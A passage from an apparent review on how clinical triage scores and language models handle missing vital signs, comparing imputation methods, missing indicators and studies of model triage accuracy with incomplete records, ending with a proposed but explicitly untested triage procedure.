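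Regression imputation predicts the missing value from the patient's other data, so a patient with a fast pulse and a fever gets a higher respiratory rate than one with neither. If the predicted rate is 21, the example model gives a risk of 1.4%. This method assumes that the data are missing at random, meaning that patients with similar records have similar respiratory rates, whether or not anyone measured them. The program only has to store a few formulas. Like mean filling, however, regression imputation fills in a single number as if it were certain, so it tends to underestimate low risks.

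### Multiple imputation

Multiple imputation keeps the uncertainty. The program draws several plausible respiratory rates for the patient, calculates a risk from each and averages the risks. If it draws 16 and 30 equally often, the average is the correct 2.9%. If it instead averages the log-odds and then converts that average to a risk, it gets 1.9%, the same as if it had filled in the mean rate.

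The number of draws matters too. Five draws might give 16 three times and 30 twice, for a risk of 2.5%, or the reverse, for 3.4%. One time in 16, all five would be the same, and the risk would be 0.7% or 5.2%. A triage program should therefore make many draws, or calculate the average directly, so that a patient's score doesn't change when someone reopens the record.

Like regression imputation, the usual form of the method assumes that data are missing at random, so it has the same weakness when readings fail mostly in the sickest patients.

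*Developing clinical prediction models*, a step-by-step guide, describes multiple imputation as the usual recommendation for handling missing values when building a model. It is harder to use at the bedside, partly because researchers normally use the outcome to help fill the gaps, and nobody knows the outcome at triage. For example, a patient who died is more likely to have been breathing fast. Hoogland, Barreveld and colleagues add, in *Handling missing predictor values when validating and applying a prediction model to new patients*, that a deployed program has to fill the gaps for one new patient, while the standard methods work on a whole dataset. The developers therefore have to supply the imputation formulas along with the model.

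### Missing indicators

A missing indicator is an extra input, M, that equals 1 when the rate is missing and 0 when it isn't. The formula becomes:

log-odds = −5 + 0.15 × (respiratory rate − 16) + c × M

The program still has to fill in a number for the missing value, but in a simple model like this one the choice hardly matters. Suppose that 2.9% of the uncounted patients in the training data deteriorated. Training sets c to about 1.5 if the program fills in 16, or to about 0.45 if it fills in 23, and either way an uncounted patient gets a risk of 2.9%.

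The weight c depends on which patients go unmeasured. In the two hypothetical emergency departments described earlier, 0.3% of patients without vital signs died in one and 1.1% in the other. If those had been the deterioration rates in the training data, and the program filled in 16, c would be about −0.8 in the first department and +0.5 in the second. A missing respiratory rate would then multiply the odds of deterioration by 0.4 in the first department's model and by 1.6 in the second's. The method works only while staff skip the measurement for the same reasons as in the training data.

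A variant sorts each input into categories, including one for missing values, so a respiratory rate is low, normal, high or unknown. This lets a model treat both low and high values as dangerous, but the model can't distinguish 25 breaths a minute from 40.

If the record holds the reason for each gap, a model can have one indicator for "not attempted" and another for "attempted, no reading". A single indicator would give the same weight to a patient with a cut finger, whose oxygen saturation nobody measured, and a patient whose pulse the oximeter can't find. Failed attempts are rare, so the hospital must have recorded reasons for a long time to have enough examples for training.

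Indicators may help only modestly at a triage desk, where each patient usually has data from only one point in time. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data* (Ehrig, Bullock et al., 2025) notes that recent work found little gain from them with such data.

### Tree models that route gaps themselves

A decision tree sorts patients with a series of questions, such as whether the respiratory rate is above 22. XGBoost, a widely used program, adds up the results of many small trees. *Alert-List Concordance for Evaluating Imputation Strategies in ICU Sepsis Prediction* (Siddappa, Raju and colleagues, 2026) explains that XGBoost accepts missing values directly because it learns a default direction for them at each question. During training, the software in effect tries sending patients with no recorded respiratory rate down each branch and keeps the direction that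 fits their outcomes better.

A decision tree can send missing values in different directions at different splits. If an earlier split has separated patients by age, the tree can treat an unrecorded rate as harmless in a 24-year-old and as a warning in an 80-year-old. It can therefore sometimes distinguish unmeasured patients who are barely ill from those who are close to death, whereas a single indicator groups them together.

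Routing relies on the same assumption as a missing indicator, but the assumption is harder to see. Because nobody chose a number to fill the gap, people may not notice that the trees send most unmeasured patients the same way as those with normal readings. If the training data contain almost no gaps in an input, little evidence also supports the direction the software picks for missing values of that input.

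### A separate model for each pattern of gaps

Developers can also fit one formula for patients with a recorded respiratory rate and another for patients without one. In the one-input example, the second formula has no inputs, so it gives all patients without a recorded rate the same risk score, which is the proportion of such patients in the training data who deteriorated.

Pattern sub-models don't require missing values to be filled in, but their number grows quickly. Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods across the Stages of Producing Clinical Prediction Models*, point out that a model with P inputs needs 2^P sub-models. Four vital signs need 16, and six need 64. Some sub-models will be built from very few patients. In the Beijing emergency department described earlier, only about 190 of 161,196 records included a respiratory rate,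 so every sub-model that used the rate would have to be built from those records.

Each formula also assumes that its pattern of missing values will keep occurring for the same reasons. If a department's only oximeter breaks, patients whose oxygen saturation would normally have been measured are scored with the formula fitted to patients whom staff had chosen not to measure.

### Training with inputs randomly removed

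A developer can prepare a model for missing inputs by hiding some at random during training, so that the model has to predict the outcome from the rest. Suppose that staff measured every patient's respiratory rate, that half the patients were breathing at 16 breaths a minute and half at 30, and that the software hides the rate for a third of them. Because it picks these patients at random, about 2.9% of them deteriorate, and the model learns to give that risk when the rate is missing. It can't learn from these patients that unmeasured patients are well. If the data also contain real gaps, the model learns a mixture of the risk in patients whose rate was hidden and the risk in patients whose rate was never recorded.

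Using the average risk of similar patients with readings assumes that vital signs are missing effectively at random. If a patient's reading failed because of poor circulation, that average may be far too low.

Yang and Mitr (2026) tried a related method in *Improving Pediatric Emergency Department Triage with Modality Dropout in Late Fusion Multimodal EHR Models*, using a model that predicts the ESI level. One part of the model reads a table of vital signs, pain score, age and sex, and another reads the patient's main complaint as text. During training, they hid the whole table or the whole text at random. They trained the model on adults and tested it on both adults and children. They measured its agreement with the recorded ESI levels on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

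Hiding each part of the input 30–40% of the time during training raised agreement negligibly in adults, from 0.633 to 0.636, and from 0.331 to 0.351 in children. At 50%, agreement fell steeply in both groups. With the table blanked out, the model trained with 40% removal still matched the recorded level for 56.3% of teenagers, compared with 59.4% with complete inputs. In infants and toddlers, the table mattered far more than the text. Yang and Mitr never hid one vital sign at a time, so their results don't show whether the method helps when only the respiratory rate is missing.

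### Keeping to one method

A model goes through at least three stages: researchers build it, test it on new patients and put it into use. Tsvetanova and colleagues examined what happens when missing values are handled differently from one stage to the next. They simulated 600 scenarios, each with 100,000 patients for building a model and 100,000 for testing it, and also analysed data from 6,600 lung operations.

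If staff must enter every value before the program gives a result, the researchers recommend building and testing the model on complete data, or on data completed by multiple imputation that uses the outcome. If the program accepts missing values, they recommend handling them the same way when building, testing and using the model. They suggest regression imputation or pattern sub-models, because both are easy to transfer to a hospital's computers.

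Published studies often break this rule. Researchers commonly test a model with multiple imputation and then use it with mean filling. This gives a misleading idea of its performance, because the test shows how the model would do if nothing were missing. Tsvetanova and colleagues cite QRISK, a British calculator for the risk of heart disease and stroke. Its developers used multiple imputation, but the deployed version fills gaps with averages and the most common categories. Tsvetanova and colleagues argue that such a tool would ideally have two models, one for complete data and one for incomplete data.

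No method worked in every scenario. When the chance that a value was missing depended on both the value itself and the outcome, every method of filling in the test data gave a wrong estimate of how the model performs with complete data. Blood pressure readings go missing this way when the cuff fails in patients who are in shock and about to die. The simulations used only two inputs and simple regression models, so they don't show how large the errors would be in a machine-learning model with dozens of inputs.

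### The VC-MAES study

The strongest published case for normal-value imputation comes from a commercial deep-learning model, the VitalCare–Major Adverse Event Score (VC-MAES). It estimates the risk that a ward patient will die, have a cardiac arrest or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care within six hours. It requires the patient's age, systolic and diastolic blood pressure, heart rate, respiratory rate and temperature. It can also use oxygen saturation, a coma score and 11 laboratory results. When one of these is missing, the program carries the last value forward, or fills in a normal value if there is no earlier one.

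Sim, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Informative Presence*, tested VC-MAES on 6,039 encounters at a South Korean hospital, 217 of which ended in one of these events. They measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had an event had a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1.

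| Model and data | AUROC |
|---|---|
| VC-MAES, all recorded data, gaps filled in the usual way | 0.918 |
| VC-MAES, vital signs and age only, everything else set to normal | 0.896 |
| VC-MAES, missing laboratory results filled with random values near the average | 0.883 |
| VC-MAES, missing laboratory results filled by multiple imputation | 0.827 |
| NEWS | 0.797 |
| Simpler model, vital signs and age | 0.831 |
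| Same simpler model, plus whether doctors ordered laboratory tests | 0.849 |

Sim and colleagues attribute the result to which patients get tested. Lactate was missing for 83% of patients without an event but only 7% of those with one. Filling in normal values therefore mostly affects patients who really were stable, while other methods give some of these patients abnormal values. Filling in random values near the average instead raised the mean score of patients without an event from 7.7 to 10.6 out of 100 and barely changed the scores of patients with an event, so the extra errors were mostly false alarms.

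The comparison probably makes normal-value imputation look better than it is. It seems likely that the company also trained VC-MAES with normal values in the gaps. If so, testing it with any other method breaks the rule of keeping to one method, and the model may have done badly with multiple imputation because it was never trained on such data. About 64% of the encounters were in obstetrics and gynaecology, which had only 10 of the 217 events, so part of the high AUROC may also come from telling those patients apart from older medical ones.

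The two simpler models are better evidence that missingness is informative, because the researchers trained each on the inputs it would use. Adding information on whether doctors had ordered tests, but not the results, raised the AUROC slightly, from 0.831 to 0.849.

The study does not justify filling in a normal respiratory rate at triage, because every patient in it had a recorded respiratory rate. The missing values were mainly laboratory tests. As with the intensive care scores, a test that a doctor chose not to order is better evidence of health than a vital sign skipped at a busy front desk. Oxygen saturation was optional, but the researchers did not separately test the effect of its absence. Six of the 13 authors gave addresses at AITRICS, the company that makes VC-MAES.

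*Clinical Context Is More Important than Data Quantity* (Sim, Cho and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up at another South Korean hospital, covered 24,359 hospital stays and reported an AUROC of 0.86. Three of its five authors worked for AITRICS. Lactate was missing in 98.7% of these stays, compared with 80.6% at the first hospital, so the two hospitals had different testing habits. Those habits could explain the difference in AUROC, but differences between the hospitals' patients could equally explain it. The researchers warn that relying on doctors' decisions to test may introduce bias, because those decisions vary between doctors and hospitals.

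### Comparing methods on the same patients

The best method depends partly on the model. Sun and colleagues compared several methods on 105,198 hospital stays at Duke, using 12 laboratory tests to predict deterioration in the next 12 hours. In models that used data from one moment at a time, carrying the last value forward, or filling in a normal value if there was no earlier one, worked best. In a model that processed each patient's results in sequence, methods that marked missing values as missing worked best, and carrying values forward generally made the results worse. Imputing missing values from the patient's other data worked worst in every model. The ranking may not hold for vital signs, because all 12 tests were blood tests, five of them routine and seven that doctors order mainly when they see a need.

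Siddappa and colleagues predicted sepsis from the records of 40,336 intensive care patients, in which 71.9% of the hourly values were missing. They filled the gaps in nine ways, trained an XGBoost model on each version, and trained a tenth on the unfilled data, using XGBoost's built-in handling of missing values. Carrying the last value forward gave the highest AUROC for each patient's peak risk, at 0.816. The model trained on unfilled data reached 0.812, and the one trained on mean-filled data reached 0.804. The seven more elaborate methods, including neural networks, ranged from 0.786 to 0.802.

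The researchers then compared which patients each model would flag if it raised an alert for the 10% at highest risk. Leaving aside carrying the last value forward, most pairs of filling methods had no statistically detectable difference in AUROC, but the two lists in each of these pairs shared only about 68–86% of their patients. The list produced by carrying the last value forward differed from each of the other lists on roughly four patients in ten. Most of the patients on whom the lists differed never developed sepsis, so changing the method mainly changed which patients triggered false alarms.

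Carrying values forward also gave little warning for the patients with sepsis whom only this method flagged, a weakness that the AUROC did not show. Those who got an early alert typically got it about 5 hours before the sepsis label, compared with 22 to 26 hours for patients whom another method also flagged. Siddappa and colleagues suggest that the method may sometimes keep using an old abnormal result when no new one has been recorded for a long time, so the patient's risk stays high whether or not they are getting worse. They left out missing indicators to isolate the effect of the filled-in values, so the study doesn't show whether indicators would have done better.

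Another limitation of the AUROC, and one that matters more for triage, is that it depends only on how the program ranks patients by risk. If a program halved every patient's predicted risk, the AUROC would stay the same, but many patients would fall below the threshold for urgent care.

The method of handling missing inputs sometimes makes little difference. *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers* (2026) used an index that combines several measurements into one summary of the body's long-term strain. The choice of method had little effect on predictions made from the index, but the researchers caution that it might matter if each component entered the model separately, as vital signs do in many triage models.

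### When measuring habits change

A model can correctly learn from its training data that unmeasured patients tend to do well, but this stops being true when staff change whom they measure. Groenwold calls one version of this problem "the curse of knowing". Once doctors learn that a measurement helps to predict an outcome, they may start to take it in more patients, which changes how a missing value relates to the outcome.

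Groenwold demonstrated the effect with 20,000 simulated patients, about 34% of whom had the outcome. One predictor was missing for about half of them, mostly those at low risk. He built one model with a missing indicator and another with multiple imputation, then applied both to new patients under four sets of measuring habits. The table gives the AUROC and the average error in the predicted risk.

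| Who gets measured when the model is in use | Missing indicator | Multiple imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly high-risk patients, as before | 0.699; error near zero | 0.622; error near zero |
| Everyone | 0.663; 10 points too high | 0.663; 4 points too low |
| A random half | 0.541; 2 points too low | 0.663; 4 points too low |
| Nobody | 0.500; 15 points too low | Cannot be calculated |

While doctors' measuring habits stayed the same, the model with the indicator scored higher than the 0.663 of a model with no missing data, because missing values also gave information about an unrecorded risk factor. When values were missing at random, it did barely better than chance. When doctors measured nobody, it gave every patient the same low risk as those doctors used to skip. In an emergency department, this could happen on a night too busy for anyone to count breaths, so the model would be most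 reassuring when staff had the least time to check.

Multiple imputation was steadier, but the simulation probably overstates how well it would work at triage. Groenwold used the outcome to fill in the missing values, and the outcome isn't yet known when a patient is triaged.

*Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) uses the term "missingness shift" for the general problem, in which the pattern of missing data changes but patients and their illnesses stay the same. A regional healthcare provider's records marked only 40.5% of 121,329 adults as vaccinated against Covid-19, although public data put the true figure for the region's adults between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many people had been vaccinated elsewhere. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded rate would jump without any change in anyone's health.

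One of their mathematical examples can be applied to triage. Suppose that ambulance crews and triage nurses both count each patient's breaths and always get the same number. At the first hospital, nearly every record has the nurse's count and almost none has the crew's, so a model trained there relies entirely on the nurse's count. At the second hospital, where the reverse is true, the model fills in the average for the missing nurse's count and ignores the crew's count, which contains the same information. It does no better than giving every patient the average risk.

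Predictions can become even worse when a model needs one input to interpret another. An oxygen saturation of 97% is reassuring in a patient breathing air, but not in one who needs 10 litres of oxygen a minute to reach it. If a new form leaves out the oxygen flow and the program treats the blank as zero, patients on a lot of oxygen look as healthy as those on none. Zhou and colleagues prove that linear models can do worse than guessing the average by any amount.

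They also show when marking the gaps solves the problem. If values are missing at random moments, or for reasons that are always recorded, the link between the recorded data, the gaps and the outcome stays the same after the shift. Suppose nurses skip the respiratory rate in patients under 30 and later raise the limit to 40. A model that has each patient's age and a missing indicator can in principle remain correct, provided it had enough data to learn from. If nurses skip the respiratory rate because a patient looks well, and nobody records how patients look, the link may change, and a missing indicator can't correct for that. This situation is more likely at a triage desk.

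## Using language models for triage when vital signs are missing

A language model reads a prompt with instructions and the patient's details, and writes a reply, such as an ESI level with a short explanation. Unlike most statistical models, it doesn't need a number for every input. If the respiratory rate is missing, it still gives a level, and the reply may look the same as for a patient with complete vital signs. Nobody has chosen a substitute value or set a weight for the missing measurement, so a hospital has to test the model to learn how it handles missing vital signs.

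### How the prompt shows a gap

Take the alert adult whose recorded NEWS2 total is 4 and whose breaths nobody has counted. The software that builds the prompt can present the missing respiratory rate in several ways:

| Method | Text in the prompt | What the model can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | No line for respiratory rate | Nothing, unless it checks for readings that ought to be there |
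| Blank | "Respiratory rate:" | The form has a field for the reading, and the field is empty |
| Marked as missing | "Respiratory rate: not recorded" | There is no reading, for an unknown reason |
| Marked with a reason | "Respiratory rate: not attempted" | Staff could probably get a reading by counting |

Leaving a missing vital sign out of the prompt takes the least programming, but it hides whether staff skipped the measurement or tried and failed. The prompt should describe a failed attempt in words, including the time and the places on the body staff tried. The software also needs to catch placeholder numbers, such as a 0 stored for a blank.

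A label helps only if the instructions specify how the model should use it. Under the ESI instructions for language models described earlier, a patient with one vital sign labeled "not attempted" and otherwise normal readings would stay at level 3.

There is little direct evidence on which wording works best. The main experiments on missing measurements deleted the information, so they don't show whether labeling it as missing would have changed the result.

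### What can go wrong

A model can mishandle this patient in at least four ways. It may ignore the missing respiratory rate and triage the patient on the other readings. It may treat the rate as normal and report a NEWS2 score of 4 as if it were complete. It may invent a value, such as "respiratory rate 16", which the next reader will take for a measurement. Or it may write "vitals stable", which implies that someone measured all the vital signs more than once.

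The first two failures are hard to tell apart because both produce the same score. An invented number is easier to catch because software can compare the model's reply with the record.

How often a language model invents findings depends partly on the model. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage*, found that versions of two medical models, MedGemma and MedLLaMA2, often added irrelevant or implausible findings. A paediatric emergency doctor also compared 50 model-written summaries with the original triage notes. None contained invented information, but about five differed from the notes, mostly because they left something out. An omission of this kind could make a vital sign such as respiratory rate appear missing when it had been recorded.

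In an example from the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health tool for the public, wrote to a simulated patient with diabetic ketoacidosis, "Your vital signs and ability to sip fluids are reassuring". The patient needed to go to an emergency department. The prompt included the vital signs, so the tool did not invent them. Neither study counted how often a model called vital signs reassuring when it had none.

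### Removing vital signs from children's records

Many tests of language models barely measure how the models handle missing vital signs, because the test records are nearly complete. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) used only emergency patients with every triage field filled in. In *ELICITED* (2026), a set of 4,041 emergency visits for testing how models gather information, each main triage field was present in at least 94.8% of visits. Results from such data are weak evidence of how a model would perform in a department like the one in Beijing, where almost no record has a respiratory rate.

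Aljohani and colleagues tested language models with the vital signs removed. They selected 353 visits with unusually complete records from about 117,600 visits to an American children's hospital, and compared each model's ESI level with the nurse's. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and is small enough to run on a hospital's own computers. They tested it both as released and after fine-tuning, or further training, on summaries of the hospital's other records, with the nurse's level as the correct answer. They also tested GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model from 2024.

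They then deleted either the vital signs or the physical examination findings from the summaries. All figures are percentages of the children tested. The last column gives the percentage whom the nurse put at level 2 and the model put at level 3, 4 or 5.

| Model and input | Total disagreement | Under-triage | Over-triage | Level 2 placed lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen, complete | 25.85 | 13.35 | 12.50 | 6.25 |
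| Fine-tuned Qwen, no examination | 28.98 | 14.49 | 14.49 | 6.53 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen, no vital signs | 29.83 | 15.91 | 13.92 | 6.82 |
| Original Qwen, complete | 51.70 | 20.74 | 30.97 | 11.36 |
| Original Qwen, no examination | 53.41 | 21.31 | 32.10 | 13.07 |
| Original Qwen, no vital signs | 53.98 | 23.86 | 30.11 | 13.07 |
| GPT-4o, complete | 56.98 | 7.41 | 49.57 | 2.28 |
| GPT-4o, no examination | 51.0 | 13.1 | 37.9 | 10.3 |
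| GPT-4o, no vital signs | 48.4 | 11.4 | 37.0 | 8.3 |

Without vital signs, the fine-tuned model disagreed with the nurse on about 14 more children and under-triaged about nine more. Aljohani and colleagues take this as a sign that such models can stay reliable when records are incomplete. That may be right, but the results could also have held steady because the model made little use of vital signs even when it had them. The summaries without vital signs still contained the examination findings, and a phrase such as "laboured breathing" can partly replace a respiratory rate. The researchers did not test the model with both vital signs and examination findings removed, although a hurried nurse may well record neither.

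The researchers also excluded children whom staff rushed past triage, including most of those at ESI level 1. Missing vital signs are most worrying in these children. Deleting a reading from a complete record imitates lost data, but not a case where a child is collapsing and nobody has time to take the reading.

### Why total disagreement is a poor safety measure

Without vital signs, GPT-4o over-triaged about 44 fewer children but under-triaged about 14 more. Its total disagreement, which adds over-triage and under-triage together, fell from 57.0% to 48.4%. But if under-triaging a child is more than about three times as bad as over-triaging one, the model did worse without the vital signs.

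The errors at level 2 changed most. GPT-4o gave a less urgent level to about eight level 2 children with complete summaries and to about 29 without vital signs. Aljohani and colleagues divide these errors by all the children in the test, so the share of level 2 children given a less urgent level must be higher than 8.3%.

A hospital that chose a model's input by total disagreement would also pick the option with more under-triage in both of these comparisons. When the original Qwen model read summaries instead of the nurses' full notes, its total disagreement fell from 59.4% to 51.7%, but under-triage rose from 6.0% to 20.7%. Giving GPT-4o passages from the ESI handbook lowered its total disagreement to 48.2%, but under-triage rose from 7.4% to 10.3%.

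Doctors reviewed the first 100 of these cases and agreed with the nurse's triage level in 74%. When given complete summaries, the fine-tuned model disagreed with the nurses about as often as the doctors did.

### ChatGPT Health with and without measurements

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health in January 2026, soon after its launch. They wrote two versions of each of 30 cases, one with only symptoms and history and one that added vital signs, laboratory results and examination findings. They ran each version 16 times, varying details such as the patient's race and sex. In the half of the cases that had a single correct answer, ChatGPT Health chose the correct urgency in 77.9% of responses to the fuller version and 54.6% of responses to the version with only symptoms and history.

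The result for emergencies went the other way:

| Correct advice | Correct with measurements (%) | Correct without measurements (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 65.6 | 4.7 |
| See a doctor within weeks | 96.9 | 89.1 |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 86.2 | 67.5 |
| Go to the emergency department | 43.8 | 53.1 |

Without measurements, the tool mostly gave more cautious advice. It recommended that 13 of 16 simulated patients with a mild sore throat see a doctor within 24–48 hours. When the prompt included a negative throat swab and a normal white cell count, it recommended that all 16 stay at home.

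The emergency row covers only two illnesses, and the difference could easily be chance. For an asthma attack, the tool under-triaged 13 of 16 patients with measurements and 15 of 16 without. For diabetic ketoacidosis, it under-triaged five of 16 with measurements and none without. The ketoacidosis blood results were only moderately abnormal, and the tool described the condition as early or mild in some of its explanations. These partly reassuring results may have led to more under-triage than having no results at all. In a separate set of four classic emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, the tool sent every patient to the emergency department, with or without measurements.

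These figures can't isolate the effect of vital signs, because Ramaswamy and colleagues removed the laboratory results and examination findings at the same time. Both versions of the prompt also included a question about what "these results" might mean, which was odd in the version without measurements because it contained no results. A sensible reply would be to ask for the results, but the prompt ruled that out by instructing the tool to choose a category even if it would normally ask questions.

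Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, object that such rules distort the results. They gave each of five models an asthma case 25 times with a forced choice of four letters and 25 times with a free-text reply. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in four of the 25 forced choices, Gemini 3 Flash in six and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. All three recommended it every time in free text, and the other two models, both Claude, recommended it every time in both formats.

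The objection is fair for a chatbot. However, the researchers could not test ChatGPT Health itself, and they used other language models to write the cases and grade the free-text replies. The objection applies less to hospital software, which usually has to produce a single category. A program that stores only the category's letter will lose any warning that the model gives only in free text.

### Headache histories with questions left out

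Other evidence on missing information comes from medical histories. In *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts*, Auger and Scott (2026) simulated 1,000 consultations about headache or facial pain. A scripted doctor covered between 20% and 100% of the standard history, and a language model wrote the patient's answers. The researchers then gave the transcripts to two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini. They did not vary vital signs.

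For two kinds of brain scan and for a lumbar puncture, which samples the fluid around the spinal cord, the models could answer yes, no, or that it was inappropriate to decide. GPT-5.2 chose the third answer 5.2% of the time with a full history and 13.8% of the time with 20% of the history. For GPT-5-mini, the figure rose from 3.5% to 7.2%. The models' lists of possible diagnoses didn't get longer when they had less history. GPT-5.2 named about 5.3 diagnoses in both cases.

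The models also had to answer how soon the patient should be seen, with no option to decline. Among patients with a life-threatening or sight-threatening illness, GPT-5.2 recommended routine follow-up or self-care for 7.0% when the history was complete and for 42.9% when it was 20% complete. For GPT-5-mini, the rate rose from 9.3% to 54.8%. Each percentage is based on only about 40 patients, but the rise is too large to be chance.

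Auger and Scott argue that human doctors, by contrast, become more careful when they know less. They did not give the transcripts to any doctors, so the size of that contrast is unknown. With four-fifths of the history missing, some of the emergencies may have looked just like a migraine. Every transcript also ended with a statement that the neurological examination was normal, which may have made a short history seem more reassuring than it should have.

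*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) builds on these results to argue more broadly that safe triage needs "reasoning from silence", meaning that a model should treat an unmentioned symptom as something nobody has asked about yet. It argues that models fail at this because their training rewards probable text and helpful answers, and neither teaches a model that missing a brain haemorrhage is far worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. The explanation is plausible, but no experiment cited in the article isolates this cause. The article also relies heavily on the headache results, so it does not independently confirm them.

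Missing information can make a model more or less cautious. ChatGPT Health sent more people to a doctor when the measurements were missing. Ramaswamy and colleagues' log lists a version of GPT-5-mini as the model behind it, and the same family of models became less cautious in the headache study. The two studies removed different information and asked different questions, and either difference could explain the contrast. A hospital can't correct for missing information by raising every patient with an incomplete record by one triage level, because it doesn't know in advance which way its model will err.

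### When the first complaint decides the level

A model can also make little use of the vital signs it is given. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on conversations between a triage nurse and a patient. The first four turns covered the chief complaint, the patient's main reason for coming. History and further details came later, and the conversations also included vital signs. The researchers asked the models for an ESI level at five points in each conversation.

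The study measured agreement with the recorded ESI level on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Given the complete written record, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.70. In 425 simulated conversations, it scored 0.39 after the first four turns and 0.35 at the end. None of the six models improved significantly as the conversations went on. Deleting blocks of later turns made almost no difference, while deleting the first four usually lowered agreement. In 50 conversations written by clinicians, agreement was generally higher, but the later turns again did not improve it significantly.

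If this holds at a real triage desk, a respiratory rate of 28 that the nurse reads out after several minutes may hardly affect the triage level. Such a model would do well in a test that deletes vital signs, because it barely uses them. The study can't show whether this happens, since it never removed the vital signs on their own. The much better score on written records suggests that the order and form of the information matter, so a program could put a short list of the vital signs, including any that are missing, at the top of the prompt.

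The researchers tried turning on the models' built-in reasoning, telling the models to work through the ESI step by step, and taking a majority vote of five answers. These changes rarely helped and often lowered agreement.

Aljohani and colleagues got similarly disappointing results. When three copies of their fine-tuned model, each with different instructions, voted on each child's triage level, under-triage rose from 13.4% to 25.0%. Adding a fourth copy to look for abnormal vital signs and other danger signs did not change any of the error rates.

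### Getting a model to ask or hold back

A nurse can count a missing respiratory rate, but a language model can only prompt someone to count it or withhold a triage level until they have. The anchoring study allowed the second option, so models could assign a level or wait for more of the conversation. Most models usually assigned a level by the halfway point, while three emergency clinicians, who were also co-authors, tended to wait longer. On the same 50 simulated conversations, the clinicians' agreement with the recorded level was 0.89 or higher, compared with 0.30 for the best model.

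Directly prompting a model to ask follow-up questions can make its diagnoses worse. This happened in an earlier test called MediQ, cited in *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026), which compares those three actions on the same incomplete cases. Sivanathan and colleagues put the loss at up to 11.3%. They also cite a randomised study of 13,917 people in which a model that systematically interviewed users about their symptoms gave more accurate diagnoses than one that let the user lead. The choice and order of questions seem to matter more than whether the model is told to ask them.

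Models also differ in how readily they ask for missing information. *PSEBench* (2026) tested models on 1,362 reports of hospital safety incidents, each with a fact missing. The Claude and Gemini families and GPT-5.5 mostly asked one question per report, although one smaller Gemini model often asked none. Three models built for medicine almost never asked, so they were not the safer choice on this measure. Llama-3.1-8B, a small general model, asked at least four questions about most reports but seldom found the missing fact.

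All these results concern histories, conversations or incident reports, so they don't show how often a model would ask for a missing respiratory rate. Vital signs should be easier, because NEWS2 needs the same few measurements every time, while a patient's history could contain hundreds of relevant facts. Ordinary software can check which measurements are missing, list them in the prompt and ask the nurse for them, without relying on the model to detect the gaps.

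The software can also work out which reading to ask for first. Sivanathan and colleagues recommend asking the question whose answer would most change what happens next. For the patient with an incomplete NEWS2 total of 4, that means asking for the respiratory rate. If the recorded readings already warrant an emergency assessment, nobody should delay it to get a missing reading.

The reply should also allow for uncertainty. *CRS-Triage* (2026) points out that existing methods may treat predictions from incomplete and fuller records as equally reliable. In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026), annotators marked messages that had insufficient information, but still gave each one a category based on the safest reasonable reading. A triage model could also return both a category and a flag for insufficient information, so that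 patients with missing data still get a place in the queue.

### What language models can add

Language models sometimes compare favourably with nurses. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses chose the correct triage level for 46.7% of children with abnormal vital signs, compared with 61.0% for ChatGPT 4o and 59.0% for xAI's Grok 3, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Staff had measured these children's vital signs, so the result doesn't show how the models handle missing ones.

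The strongest reason to use a language model on incomplete records is that it can read notes. It can find a reading such as "sats 91%" that a nurse typed in a comment. It can also use descriptions such as "too breathless to finish a sentence" or "skin cold and grey", which may be the only observations recorded when staff had no time to measure vital signs. At the hospital that Aljohani and colleagues studied, triage records had a field for extra observations when vital signs were unavailable. Their test included only records with vital signs, so it doesn't show how well a model would perform with those observations alone.

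These models seem to find information in text more easily than they weigh it. In the anchoring study, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 looked for danger signs in the part of each conversation after the chief complaint. They agreed on an average of 3.8 signs per simulated conversation at ESI level 1 and 1.8 at level 5, but these signs hardly changed the levels the models gave.

Aljohani and colleagues reported that seven of the nine models disagreed with nurses less often when they used model-extracted fields. For the original Qwen model, under-triage also fell, from 17.9% to 8.7%. These figures are more encouraging than the paper's statement that model-extracted fields worked less well than fields filled in by people.

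One reasonable design is therefore to have the language model search the notes for vital signs, quote the exact words it found, and pass the values to a fixed score such as NEWS2. A nurse can then check that "sats 91%" is today's reading and belongs to this patient. If the notes contain no reading, the model should return "not found" and the field should stay empty.

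## Deciding how the gap changes the triage category

Once a program has an incomplete score or a risk estimate, someone still has to decide how long the patient can wait. The procedure below combines published triage rules, research findings and basic decision theory. No professional body has endorsed it, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Act on any danger that is already visible. If the recorded readings, the complaint or the patient's appearance call for an urgent response, start it and take the missing readings during treatment.
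2. Treat an unobtainable reading as urgent. Call a clinician, and try another site or device while waiting.
3. Otherwise, calculate the score range, meaning the lowest and highest totals the patient could have once the missing values arrive.
4. If every total in the range calls for the same response, assign that category. If the range crosses a threshold, take the missing measurement first.
5. If staff cannot take it in time, assign a provisional category with a deadline for re-scoring.

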